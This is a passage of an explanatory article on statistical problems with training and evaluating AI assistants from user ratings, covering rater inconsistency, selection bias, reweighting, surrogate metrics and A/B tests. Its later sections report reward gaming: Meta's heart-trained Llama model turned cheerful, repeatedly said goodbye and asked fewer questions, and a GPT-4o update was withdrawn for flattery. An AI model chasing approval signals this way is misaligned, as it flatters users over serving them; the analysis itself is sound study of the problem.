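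Inconsistency may not be random, however. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators scored how harmful prompts were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half gave scores 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the 13-point gap may arise because someone who scores at random on a 100-point scale will average about 50, which looks lenient if most of the prompts are clearly harmful. Whatever the cause, averaging everyone's scores makes the prompts look less harmful than the consistent annotators considered them. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters leads to a better reward model. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, so a developer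 can't screen such people out in advance.

A rater's condition while rating may also cause errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that annotators under sustained stress may start to reward different answers, such as ones that offer immediate emotional validation. They describe how to test this hypothesis but have not measured the effect. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderators, and much less comes from people who compare ordinary answers.

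Averaging more ratings reduces the effect of users' moods if those moods vary independently from person to person and balance out over time. If a mood persists and pushes ratings in one direction, collecting more ratings won't remove that bias. Moods that many raters share also reduce the amount of independent information in the data.

The same problem affects a single user's offset. In the table above, four ratings gave a correction of 10 points, assuming their errors were independent. If the user gave all four in one frustrating evening and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the ratings count as only 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 1.6 independent ratings. V rises to 250, and the correction should fall to 5.7 points. A developer can guard against this by counting each rating from the same session as less than one, or by waiting for ratings from several different days.

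Moods that many users share are harder to correct for. If an outage or a price rise irritates most users in the same week, their ratings fall together, and offsets estimated from earlier months won't account for the drop. Comparing answers rated in the same week removes the part of the change that affected everyone equally. This comparison doesn't help if the outage hit only one country, because answers in that country's language will look worse than the rest.

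## How can the few users who rate be made to stand for the many who do not?

Correcting for strictness makes the existing ratings comparable, but most conversations never get a rating, and the ones that do are not typical. Users are more likely to rate an answer when it delights or infuriates them, when they have time, and when they don't mind sharing the conversation. This causes selection bias. Collecting more ratings doesn't reduce it, because they come from the same kinds of users in the same kinds of moods.

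### How many users rate

Companies seldom publish response rates, but figures are available for Cider Chat, a coding assistant that Google built for its own programmers. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 of these programmers over nine weeks in spring 2025. They took about 36,000 turns in some 6,300 conversations, and clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on about 200 turns. Ratings therefore covered 0.6% of turns and appeared in 2% of conversations. Everyone in the sample had made more than ten requests, so the figures leave out people who tried the tool once or twice. The hearts in Meta's study were rarer, at about 0.1% of answers. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) puts the usual range for deployed assistants at 0.5% to 5% of interactions, and reports that some kinds of conversation draw 10 to 30 times as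 many ratings as others.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 563,612 rated Claude interactions from October 2024 to November 2025. Thumbs-up made up 79.8% of the ratings, so unhappy users did not do most of the rating. The monthly share of thumbs-up ranged from 72.8% to 83.7% and was higher at the end than at the start. Better models could explain the rise, but so could a change in who rates or in what they rate. Software development, for example, made up a shrinking share of the rated interactions. The data also don't show the response rate. The full months have almost identical totals, about 42,857 ratings each, which suggests that the researchers drew a fixed number from each month.

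Reactions in users' own words lean the other way. Shi and colleagues found feedback in 12.8% of WildChat's longer conversations, with dissatisfaction about two and a half times as common as satisfaction. The programmers in the Google study expressed negative sentiment in about 7% of their turns and positive sentiment in about 1%. Nam and colleagues suggest that this is because users often have to complain to get a better answer but gain nothing from praising one. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the product and the type of feedback, so a developer can't reuse a correction from someone else's product.

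Some missing ratings do less harm than others. *Constraining Participation* (2024) reports a survey of 526 ChatGPT users. Among those who explained why they had not submitted feedback, 34.6% were unaware of the option, 26.9% lacked the time or interest, and 9.0% were unsure how to do it. Users who have never noticed the buttons don't rate good or bad answers, so their missing ratings don't distort the share of thumbs-up very much. The distortion comes from people who notice the buttons and click only when angry or only when pleased.

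### Four ways to reweight the ratings

An example shows what the standard corrections can do. An assistant has 10,000 conversations on two topics, and in both topics dissatisfied users are five times as likely to rate as satisfied ones.

| | Topic A | Topic B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Satisfied users | 7,200 (90%) | 1,200 (60%) |
| Thumbs-up | 72 (1% of the satisfied) | 60 (5% of the satisfied) |
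| Thumbs-down | 40 (5% of the dissatisfied) | 200 (25% of the dissatisfied) |

The true satisfaction rate is 8,400 out of 10,000, or 84%. The developer sees 132 thumbs-up among 372 ratings, or 35%.

Inverse-probability weighting starts from the response propensity, the probability that a given conversation receives a rating at all. If similar conversations get a rating one time in 50, each rating has to stand for 50 conversations. The estimate is

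satisfaction = Σ (yᵢ / pᵢ) / Σ (1 / pᵢ)

where the sums run over the rated conversations, yᵢ is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down, and pᵢ is the response propensity. Users rated 112 of the 8,000 conversations on topic A, a propensity of 1.4%, and 260 of the 2,000 on topic B, a propensity of 13%. Each rating in A therefore gets a weight of 71 and each rating in B a weight of 7.7. The estimate rises from 35% to 56%.

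In a real product, the propensity depends on much more than the topic, so developers train a model to predict it. *Why We Read Wikipedia* (2017) describes a model trained on server logs to distinguish people who had answered a survey of Wikipedia's readers from a control group of ordinary readers, using information such as country, time of day and browsing behaviour. The researchers derived each answer's weight from the model's prediction. TikTok places short surveys in users' video feeds, and *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicts whether a user who sees one will submit an answer. One of its most important inputs is how many surveys the user has answered before. TikTok weights each answer by one divided by the predicted probability. After TikTok launched the survey system, reports of videos fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%, though these figures don't isolate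 the effect of the weights.

Post-stratification reaches the same goal by averaging within groups and then combining the groups by their true share of all conversations:

satisfaction = Σ (N_c / N) × (share of thumbs-up among the ratings in group c)

N_c is the number of conversations in group c, and N is the total. In the example, this gives 0.8 × 64.3% + 0.2 × 23.1% = 56%, the same as before, because both calculations use only the topic. Grouping works less well when there are many features. With 50 topics, 20 languages and 3 subscription plans, there are 3,000 groups, and a developer with a few thousand ratings will have no ratings in many of them. The Wikipedia researchers chose inverse-probability weighting for this reason.

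Raking avoids the empty groups by matching the totals for each feature and ignoring their combinations. Imagine 100 ratings from people who use an assistant for coding or writing, on a phone or a computer:

| | Phone | Computer | Total | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 10 | 50 | 60 | 40% |
| Writing | 20 | 20 | 40 | 60% |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 | |
| True share | 50% | 50% | | |

The developer first multiplies the coding ratings by 40/60 and the writing ratings by 60/40. The topics now have the right shares, but phones account for only 37%. Scaling phone ratings up and computer ratings down fixes that but pushes coding down to 35%, so the developer adjusts the topics again. After a few rounds, both topics and devices have the right shares. Each rating about writing on a phone ends up counting as 1.96 ratings, and each rating about coding on a computer as 0.58. Raking can go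 wrong when a particular combination is unusual, for example if phone users who write code are far less satisfied than either phone users or coders in general.

Multilevel regression with post-stratification, which pollsters use to estimate opinion in each US state from one national poll, fills the empty groups with predictions. A model for the ratings might be

log-odds of a thumbs-up = overall level + topic term + language term + plan term

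Shrinkage pulls the terms for rare topics and languages towards the average. If nobody on the free plan has rated an answer about tax in Portuguese, the model still predicts that group's ratings from those of other free users, other people who asked about tax, and other Portuguese speakers. The developer then averages the predictions, weighting each by its group's true share of conversations.

All four methods assume that, among conversations alike in the chosen features, whether a user rates is unrelated to whether she is satisfied. That assumption is false in the example, so weighting by topic raises the estimate only from 35% to 56%, when the true figure is 84%.

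### The price of large weights

Weighting also makes an estimate less stable, because a few heavily weighted ratings can dominate it. A standard approximation, due to the statistician Leslie Kish, expresses the loss as an effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

The effective sample size equals the number of ratings when all weights are equal. With the topic weights in the example, it is about 170, so the 372 weighted ratings are about as informative as 170 equally weighted ones.

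The estimate becomes much less stable when a large group has hardly any ratings. If the example also includes a topic C with 2,000 conversations and a single rating, that rating gets a weight of 2,000, and the effective sample size drops from 170 to 31. One person's rating then determines a sixth of the overall estimate. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) names this instability as one of two main difficulties with inverse-probability weighting in recommender systems. The other is that the results depend heavily on accurate propensities.

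The usual remedy for extreme weights is clipping, which *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) describes. The developer chooses a minimum propensity and raises any lower estimate to it. A minimum of 0.5% caps the weights at 200 and restores the effective sample size to 166. But topic C then counts as 200 conversations instead of 2,000, so a sixth of the assistant's traffic has only 2% of the influence. Clipping makes the estimate more stable but biases it by giving too little weight to the users who rate least.

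### When satisfaction affects who rates

To get from 56% to 84%, the developer needs to know how much more often dissatisfied users rate than satisfied ones. Call this ratio κ. If κ is 5, each thumbs-down represents a fifth as many people as a thumbs-up on the same topic, so

satisfaction = thumbs-up / (thumbs-up + thumbs-down / κ)

Applying the formula to each topic, and then combining the topics by their share of conversations, gives these results:

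| Assumed κ | Topic A | Topic B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 23% | 56% |
| 2 | 78% | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 90% | 60% | 84% |
| 10 | 95% | 75% | 91% |

Using the true ratio gives the correct share of satisfied users. A developer who guesses a ratio of 2 concludes that 70% of users are satisfied, and one who guesses 10 concludes that 91% are.

The developer can't tell from the ratings which guess is right, because the two counts for each topic, thumbs-up and thumbs-down, depend on three unknowns: the share of satisfied users q, the rate r₊ at which satisfied users click, and the rate r₋ at which dissatisfied users click.

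thumbs-up per conversation = q × r₊

thumbs-down per conversation = (1 − q) × r₋

On topic A, 0.9% of users gave a positive rating and 0.5% gave a negative one. These figures fit an assistant that satisfies 90% of users, if 1% of satisfied users and 5% of dissatisfied users click. They also fit one that satisfies 50%, with click rates of 1.8% and 1%, or 30%, with rates of 3% and 0.7%. Ten times as many conversations would make the figures more precise but would not rule out any of these explanations. We can conclude from these ratings only that at least 0.9% of users were satisfied and at least 0.5% were not.

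### A test with simulated ratings

Morandi and Viswanathan, at Cisco, tested whether a rough guess at the click rates is enough. They needed data in which the truth was known, so they used UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts and answers that GPT-4 has scored from 1 to 10. They took 5,000 prompts with four answers each and counted a score of 7 or more as satisfactory. An algorithm sorted about half of the prompts into 18 topics, and the researchers dropped the rest, which it could not place.

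They then simulated the ratings. Each topic got a basic response rate between 2% and 12%, and dissatisfied users in that topic rated between 1 and 10 times as often as satisfied ones. The estimates were as follows:

| Method | Estimated satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Truth | 62.5% |
| Raw share of thumbs-up | 26.2% |
| Inverse-probability weighting by topic | 37.9% |
| Same two click rates for every topic, estimated from the data | 84.7% |
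| Separate click rates for each topic, with rough guesses supplied | 54.8% |

The guesses in the last row were that satisfied users rate about 7% of the time and that dissatisfied users rate about 2.5 times as often. Both guesses were loose, so the model's estimates could differ from them. Without the guesses, the same model estimated 30.0%.

The model with guesses came closest, but its 95% interval, the range to which it assigned a 95% probability, ran from 37.6% to 72.0%. The researchers repeated the simulation 50 times with new random click rates, and the interval contained the true value every time. However, it was typically 40 points wide, and in 45 of the 50 runs the central estimate was too low. A developer could use an interval that wide to confirm that an assistant is not a disaster, but not to determine whether this month's version is better than last month's.

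When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to rate, the model with guesses was off by 12.5 points, because its guess that dissatisfied users rate more often was wrong here. The raw share was off by 2.5 points, and weighting by topic was off by 0.2.

The test was also easier than real use. Users rated 16.7% of the simulated conversations, several times the rates that companies see. GPT-4's scores were used as the measure of users' satisfaction, and every simulated user who rated did so truthfully. The guess of 7% is the midpoint of the 2% to 12% range from which the simulator drew its basic response rates, and a developer with a real product has no such range to consult.

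### Can a dashboard supply the ratio?

Morandi and Viswanathan argue that developers can guess κ from the feedback dashboard, which counts thumbs-up and thumbs-down but doesn't measure quality. If there are twice as many thumbs-down as thumbs-up, they take κ to be about 2.

But those counts mix willingness to rate with quality. Dividing the equation for thumbs-down by the one for thumbs-up gives

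κ = (thumbs-down / thumbs-up) × q / (1 − q)

The shortcut is correct only when q is 50%, and q is what the developer wants to find out. Putting the dashboard's κ into the formula for satisfaction gives 50%, whatever the counts were. Morandi and Viswanathan's model partly avoids this problem because it treats the ratio as a loose guess and lets it vary between topics, but the guess is still based on the assumption that q is 50%.

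They acknowledge that the shortcut involves guessing q, but argue that the error is small if q is between 30% and 70%, a range they call wider than is reasonable for any commercial product. Yet the paper opens with a deployed system whose true quality was 83%, well outside that range, although only 34% of its ratings were thumbs-up. Applied to that system's dashboard, the shortcut would give a κ of about 2, while the formula with the true quality gives about 9.5. Some of the difference may come from pooling topics. In the two-topic example, κ is 5 within each topic but about 9.5 overall, because topic B, where people rate much more often, has half of the dissatisfied users but only a seventh of the satisfied ones. Even so, a developer who used 2 where the ratio within topics was 5 would estimate quality at 70% instead of 84%.

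Claude's ratings show the same ambiguity in the other direction. They are 79.8% thumbs-up, or about one thumbs-down for every four thumbs-up, so the shortcut would put κ at 0.25 and imply that satisfied users are four times as likely to click as dissatisfied ones. If 95% of Claude's users were satisfied, κ would be 4.8, and dissatisfied users would be nearly five times as likely to click.

Morandi and Viswanathan also recommend setting the guesses once and keeping them when the model changes, because the guesses describe how people use the buttons. That is reasonable for κ, but not for a number read from the dashboard, which changes with the assistant's quality. If satisfaction on topic A rose from 90% to 95% and users' habits stayed the same, the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up would fall from 0.56 to 0.26. A developer who recalibrated at that point would wrongly conclude that users had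 become more forgiving, when in fact the assistant had improved.

### How much of this matters for training

Selection bias does less damage to a reward than to an estimate of satisfaction, as long as κ is the same everywhere. Among people who rate,

log-odds of a thumbs-up = log-odds of satisfaction − log κ

If κ is 5 for all answers, a reward model trained on thumbs scores every answer 1.6 points too low. This constant shift, like the correction for oversampled hearts, doesn't change how answers rank.

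Problems arise when κ depends on the kind of answer. A user whose script fails sees an error message and may well be annoyed enough to rate the answer, whereas a user given useless written instructions may just forget them. If κ is 5 for scripts and 2 for written instructions, a script scores 0.9 points below instructions that satisfy just as many people. The assistant then learns to avoid scripts, as it would if programmers were stricter raters. Estimating each rater's strictness wouldn't reveal the cause, because the people who rate may all have ordinary standards.

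Weighting by topic is also useful in training. Topic B accounts for 20% of the conversations in the example but 70% of the ratings, so it would dominate a reward model's training. Dividing each rating's loss by its response propensity restores each topic to its share of conversations, but reduces stability, as described above.

### When the only signal is positive

Users can rate an answer thumbs up or thumbs down, but many other signals, such as copying an answer, occur only when the user liked it. With these signals, a dissatisfied user looks the same as a satisfied one who did nothing. Meta's classifier counted every answer without a heart as a negative. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes ImplicitRM, a method that doesn't treat missing feedback as dislike.

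ImplicitRM trains two models side by side. One estimates L, the probability that the user liked the answer, and the other estimates A, the probability that she is inclined to act on answers of this kind. She copies the answer only if both are true. An answer that nobody copied could therefore belong to any of three groups: liked by a passive user, disliked by an active one, or disliked by a passive one. The probability that the user liked it anyway is

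P(liked, given no copy) = L × (1 − A) / (1 − L × A)

Two answers might each have an 80% chance of having pleased the user. The first is a definition of the kind students paste into their notes, so A, the chance that a pleased user copies the answer, is 0.9. If the user doesn't copy it, the chance that she liked it drops to 29%. The second is a reply in a casual chat, where hardly anyone copies anything, so A is 0.1 and not copying lowers the chance only to 78%. ImplicitRM uses these probabilities as labels to update both models, then recalculates the probabilities and repeats.

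Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets of rated answers, using the ratings to simulate which answers users would copy. They measured R², the share of the variation in true preferences that a reward model explains. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety, ImplicitRM reached 0.79, compared with 0.55 for the simple method of treating silence as dislike and 0.75 for the best of 14 other methods. On HelpSteer, which scores helpfulness, ImplicitRM reached 0.31, the simple method 0.12 and the best other method 0.28. The advantage over the simple method was largest when few satisfied users copied answers, as is normal. The researchers also used the reward models to train an assistant, and had another language model judge its answers to harmful requests. On HarmBench, a set of such requests, the judge rated 93% of the answers safe with ImplicitRM and 84% with the simple method.

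The "unbiased" in the title depends on a strong condition. Wang and colleagues prove that their training loss equals, on average, the loss they would get from users' true preferences if the estimated probabilities of the groups are already correct. But those probabilities are calculated from L, which the reward model is supposed to learn. The derivation also assumes that, for a given prompt and answer, a user's inclination to act does not depend on whether she liked the answer.

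The two-counts problem also arises here, in a more severe form. Copying reveals only the product of L and A. If 24% of users copy an answer, 80% may have liked it and 30% of those acted, or 30% may have liked it and 80% of those acted. Swapping the two models' estimates would fit the data equally well, so something else, such as the models' starting values, must determine which estimate is which. The experiments don't establish how well the method works for real users. According to the paper's appendix, every liked answer in the simulation had the same chance of producing a copy, whatever its subject. The simulation therefore tests whether the method can identify satisfied users among those who gave no signal, but not whether it can handle people copying definitions more often than chat.

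### Asking a random sample

All of these problems come from letting users decide whether to rate. A developer can instead pick conversations at random and ask the users in them for ratings. Recommender researchers have used random selection to expose selection bias. Yu and colleagues describe a study in which Marlin and colleagues had people rate randomly chosen items, and these ratings were distributed differently from ratings of items people had chosen for themselves.

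A small random sample can give an accurate estimate. If 1,000 randomly chosen users all answer and 84% are satisfied, the margin of error is about 2.3 points. The raw share of thumbs in the example is wrong by 49 points, and collecting a million ratings would not reduce that error.

The survey also supplies what the thumbs lack. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* describes the standard calculation, which uses Bayes' rule:

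r₊ = (share of ratings that are thumbs-up × overall response rate) / share of all users who are satisfied

The first two quantities come from the logs, and the third comes from the random sample. On topic A, this gives 64.3% × 1.4% / 90% = 1%, and the same calculation for dissatisfied users gives 5%, so κ is 5. The developer can use this value to correct all the thumbs on that topic, including those from later weeks if users' habits haven't changed. The survey should measure the same thing as the thumbs. If it asks whether the answer was accurate and people use thumbs to show whether they enjoyed it, the difference in meaning will appear in the calculation as a difference in willingness to rate.

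Of course, many people ignore surveys too. Say that the developer asks 1,000 users and 300 reply, of whom 75% are satisfied. The 700 who didn't reply may be happier or unhappier, and the 300 replies can't show which. In 1946 the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz worked out how to handle this for postal questionnaires: choose a random sample of the people who didn't reply, and make a much greater effort to reach them. The developer might pick 100 of the 700 and offer each a month's free subscription for one click. If all 100 answer and 90% are satisfied, the estimate is

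0.3 × 75% + 0.7 × 90% = 85.5%

Without the follow-up, the estimate would have been 75%. Each of the 100 late answers represents seven people, which reduces the effective sample size from 400 to 192, but the extra uncertainty is small compared with the 10 points of bias the follow-up removes.

If only 60 of the 100 answer, the developer can still calculate how much uncertainty remains. The 40 who did not answer represent 280 of the original 1,000 users. If 90% of the 60 were satisfied, overall satisfaction lies between 60%, if none of those 280 were satisfied, and 88%, if all of them were. Without the follow-up, the range would have been 23% to 93%. These ranges ignore ordinary sampling error, but they show why it is usually better to follow up persistently with a few people than to send the survey to many more.

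A survey can also reach people who avoid rating because a click would share their conversation, such as a woman who has just discussed a biopsy. The developer could ask her for a yes-or-no rating and promise not to collect the conversation. Her answer can't train a reward model without the conversation's text, but it can count toward the estimate for medical questions if the developer records the topic.

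Another option is to have annotators judge randomly chosen conversations, which removes non-response. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend using a small set of these judgments to check any corrected estimate. But annotators can't see, for example, whether a formula worked in the user's spreadsheet, so their judgments measure a slightly different kind of quality than user ratings do.

### Whom the ratings should represent

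Every method in this section weights the ratings to match some larger group, and the developer has to choose the group. The choice can matter as much as the correction. Suppose that the 8,000 conversations on topic A came from 100 heavy users with 80 conversations each, and the 2,000 on topic B came from 1,000 light users with two each. Counting every conversation equally, satisfaction is 84%. Counting every user equally, it is

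(100 × 90% + 1,000 × 60%) / 1,100 = 63%

Both figures are correct, but the first describes a typical conversation and the second describes a typical user. The developer can get the second from a log of conversations by dividing each conversation's weight by the number of conversations its user had, or from a survey by sampling users at random instead of conversations.

Counting conversations equally is the default because logs are organized by conversation, and it works well for finding the most frequent faults. But in this example it gives a heavy user 40 times the influence of a light one, and people become heavy users partly because the assistant already suits them. Someone who gave up after two bad answers contributes only two conversations. Weighting the reward by conversation therefore tends to improve the assistant for people who already like it. Counting users equally gives more weight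 to people who are about to stop using it.

The logs may not cover all of a company's users. OpenAI notes that its published data on ChatGPT use include only individual accounts and exclude enterprise customers and its coding tool Codex, so they probably under-represent business and technical work. A developer who weighted ratings to match those data would train the assistant mainly for individual consumers.

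A company might also want its assistant to reflect the views of the public, for instance on how it should discuss politics or what it should refuse to do. Then each member of the public should count equally, whether or not she uses the assistant. Weighting ratings to match census figures can correct for differences in age and region, but a 70-year-old who uses an assistant every day may have little in common with one who refuses to use one. No weight can make up for people who have rated nothing, so the company would have to recruit some of them to rate answers, which would make them annotators rather than users under the definitions used here.

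## Does a better rating mean the user was better served?

Even if every user rated every answer honestly, the ratings would show only how many users liked their answers at the time. A user may like an answer that later costs her money, or dislike one that saves her from a mistake. Companies that run websites and apps have long had the same problem with clicks and likes, and their methods for dealing with it also apply to assistants.

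### Testing a change

An A/B test assigns users to versions at random. Apart from the version they use, the groups differ only by chance, so the test can show whether a change caused a difference. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report what 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities concluded about such tests at a workshop. Platforms with over 10 million monthly users run 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, each typically lasting between three days and three months.

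Each test produces many measurements, and some shift by chance. If a company checks 20 unrelated measures of a change that does nothing, there is a 64% chance that at least one shows a statistically significant difference, meaning one that luck alone would produce less than 5% of the time. Someone who wants to launch the change could then report only that measure. To prevent this, companies agree beforehand on a single measure of success, called the overall evaluation criterion. For an assistant, it might be the share of users still active six months later.

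Raising almost any single measure can harm something else, so companies add guardrails, which are measures that must not get worse. An assistant's guardrails might include accuracy on a fixed set of questions and the share of unsafe answers.

A test that finds no significant drop in task completion doesn't show that there was no drop, though it is often read that way. Suppose users complete 80% of their tasks with the current version and 79% with the new one, in a test with 2,000 users in each group and one task per user. The difference is not significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 3.5 percentage points to a gain of 1.5. A company that accepts a loss of at most one point can't launch on this evidence. Even if the two versions had equal completion rates in the test, the company would need about 12,300 users in each group to rule out a larger loss.

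Guardrails also can't catch a fault that nobody measures. OpenAI's A/B tests looked favourable before the GPT-4o update that it withdrew for flattery.

### When a quick measure can stand in for a slow one

A company can't wait six months to judge every change, so it uses a quick measure, such as thumbs-up in the first week, to stand in for the slow one. Statisticians call the quick measure a surrogate. *PROXIMA* (2026), which describes a method for checking surrogates, traces the theory to criteria that Prentice published in 1989. The central requirement is that the change affects the slow outcome only through the quick measure. Roughly,

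effect on the outcome = b × effect on the quick measure + d

Here b is how much the outcome changes when the quick measure moves, and d is the effect of the change on the outcome by every other route. The quick measure is a valid stand-in for the outcome if d is zero and b is causal.

A correlation between the two measures doesn't establish either condition. Suppose half of an assistant's users are enthusiasts, who click thumbs-up on 4% of answers and return the next month 80% of the time. The other half click on 1% of answers and return 40% of the time. Across users, thumbs-up predicts returning very well. The company then adds a cheerful closing sentence to every answer, which doubles how often both groups click but doesn't affect whether they return. An analyst who fitted a line to the old data would expect the share who return to rise from 60% to 93%, but it stays at 60%.

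The other routes can also move the outcome in the opposite direction from the quick measure. If the assistant drops its warnings, more users may click thumbs-up, but some may act on bad advice and leave for good. Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when the quick measure rises and the outcome falls.

The specialists at the workshop expected this kind of bias in data from ordinary use, because people with more free time are more active both now and later. In a 21-month advertising experiment on Pandora, a music service, various statistical methods for such data often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, sometimes with the wrong sign.

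Learning the relationship from past experiments is safer. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) describes how to combine several quick measures into one, using a company's record of A/B tests. But chance differences between test groups can mislead this approach. If one group happens to contain more enthusiasts, both its thumbs-up and its return visits will be higher, even if the change did nothing. Over hundreds of small tests, these chance differences make the two measures look closely linked. One remedy is to split each test's users into random halves and take the quick measure from one half and the slow outcome from the other, so that the same chance differences don't affect both.

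There is some disagreement about how many quick measures to use. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) advises starting with as many relevant measures as feasible, because a small set may miss some of the ways a change affects the outcome. The workshop's participants generally preferred simple measures, since managers distrust a score when nobody can explain why it changed.

Stand-ins often work well. *PROXIMA* cites a study of 200 A/B tests at Netflix in which predictions made after 14 days were 95% consistent with outcomes after 63 days, but their precision for launch decisions was 79%. Consistency can be high simply because many changes have no detectable effect, so precision is more useful to a company deciding whether to launch. Sigerson and colleagues also report that the direction of an effect rarely reverses over time, and that the best stand-in is often the short-run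 version of the same measure, such as using this week's visits to predict visits in six months.

However, changes to the quality of content can have opposite effects in the short and long term. When Facebook removed some quality controls from its ranking for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time fell by 0.5% in the first three weeks but was up after three months. Training an assistant on a new reward changes the content of its answers, so such reversals may be more common with assistants than in the average website test.

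Training also optimizes the quick measure directly, which can break its link to the long-term outcome. One participant gave the example of a company that finds a link between activity on day 7 and activity on day 60, and then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60 as it did before.

### Meta's heart reactions

Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* gives an unusually full public account of training an assistant on such a stand-in. The researchers chose the heart emoji partly because people who gave hearts were more likely to come back. They compared users' reactions on their first day with whether they were active between days 8 and 14, controlling for factors such as the number of prompts on the first day. When the share of answers with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds of returning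 were 8% higher. The same increase in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

This is a correlation across users, like the one in the example with enthusiasts. Hearts appear on only about 0.1% of messages, so a 28% increase, the largest in the study, adds 0.028 percentage points rather than ten. Even if the correlation were entirely causal, the odds of returning would rise by only about 0.02% at the same rate, enough to move a return rate of 30% to 30.005%. The regression therefore gives almost no reason to expect that earning more hearts would bring more people back. The A/B tests measured hearts, and the researchers leave optimising for retention and trust to future work.

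They also tested whether their reward model could predict hearts. For each of ten versions of the assistant, they averaged the reward model's scores on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts and compared that average with the change in hearts when real users tried the version. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.80 to 0.99, but even the low end is a strong correlation. The scores and the hearts came from different conversations, so the correlation can't be due to chance features of a shared set of conversations.

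The test shows that the reward model predicts hearts, but not that it predicts satisfaction. None of the ten versions had been trained to earn hearts, so the test provides little evidence about versions that had. The researchers suggest using the score to block releases that would reduce hearts, but only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality, instruction following and safety. They write that the score alone would give too much weight to a positive tone.

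They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight on the heart reward, and randomly assigned users to the versions.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts, relative to no weight | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The model learned this pattern. When a user typed gibberish, the most heavily trained version wished them a fantastic rest of the day and said goodbye, turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

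The goodbyes explain little of the gain, though. If they still received hearts at twice the average rate, the extra goodbyes would account for about 2 of the 28 points. Most of the rest probably came from tone. The researchers found the answers more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, while their average length changed by no more than 2%. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. Someone who wants company may be better served by a warmer assistant, but a count of hearts doesn't separate that person from someone who wanted advice and got encouragement.

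The percentages for helpfulness are also hard to interpret because the zero point of a pairwise reward model is arbitrary. They are based on predictions of annotators' preferences, not on measurements of harm to users.

### Is the 9.7% real?

The smaller gain in hearts is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 18.7%. Meta's calculation uses a million prompts per group, so a baseline rate of 0.1% means about 1,000 hearts without the heart reward and 1,097 with it. The difference of 97 hearts has a standard error of about 46, the square root of 1,000 + 1,097. That puts the difference 2.12 standard errors from zero (p = 0.034).

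This calculation understates the uncertainty because it treats every prompt as independent, as if a million different people had each sent one. Meta assigned users, not individual prompts, to versions, and users send many prompts. Some people give hearts freely and others never do, so one user can add several hearts to a version's total.

If the variance is just 17% higher than Meta assumed, the result is no longer significant at the 5% level. For example, if nine out of ten people who gave hearts gave one and the tenth gave two, the variance would be 18% higher and p would be 0.051. If everyone who gave hearts gave two, p would be 0.13. The 28% gain is much safer, because the variance would have to be about nine times as high before it stopped being significant.

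The 9.7% gain may still be real. Each group received at least a million prompts, so the actual numbers may have been larger than those in the calculation. The gain also grew with the weight on hearts, as one would expect if it were real. Meta could settle this by calculating how often each user gave a heart and comparing users instead of prompts. The same correction applies to any A/B test of thumbs, since people who rate once are likely to rate again.

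### Better essays, lower ratings

Users can give more hearts even when annotators would find the answers less helpful. By contrast, an experiment at Microsoft Research found that better work came with lower ratings. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) asked 297 people in the United States to write two professional briefs with an AI assistant, one on whether a city should give its employees a four-day week and the other advising a company on introducing hybrid work.

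For the first brief, 144 participants used an ordinary chat window next to an editable document. The other 153 also got panels that made them plan before the assistant wrote a draft. The first panel appeared after their first request and contained questions about the message, the intended reader, what the reader should do and how deep the brief should go. The second then gave them choices of analysis, structure and points to consider. Everyone wrote the second brief without the panels.

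A language model scored the briefs on seven qualities from 1 to 4. The researchers removed the formatting first, because briefs written with the panels had more headings and the model had scored them higher for that. On average, the panels raised the score by 0.09 points, or about 0.29 standard deviations. The group that had used the panels also scored 0.07 points higher on the second brief. Human raters scored a sample of 107 briefs with the formatting left in and found larger gaps, of 0.44 and 0.43 points. The headings may account for part of these gaps.

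Yet participants who used the panels rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale and felt less in control. They also reported a higher mental load, 4.7 compared with 4.0 on a ten-point scale. Three days later, 65% of them remembered the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of the others, but only 159 people answered that survey and the estimate is imprecise. The smaller effects also call for some caution because the researchers did not register their analysis in advance.

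If the company had run this as an A/B test and judged it by helpfulness ratings, it would have removed the panels. A reward based on those ratings would similarly teach an assistant to start writing at once instead of asking what the user needs.

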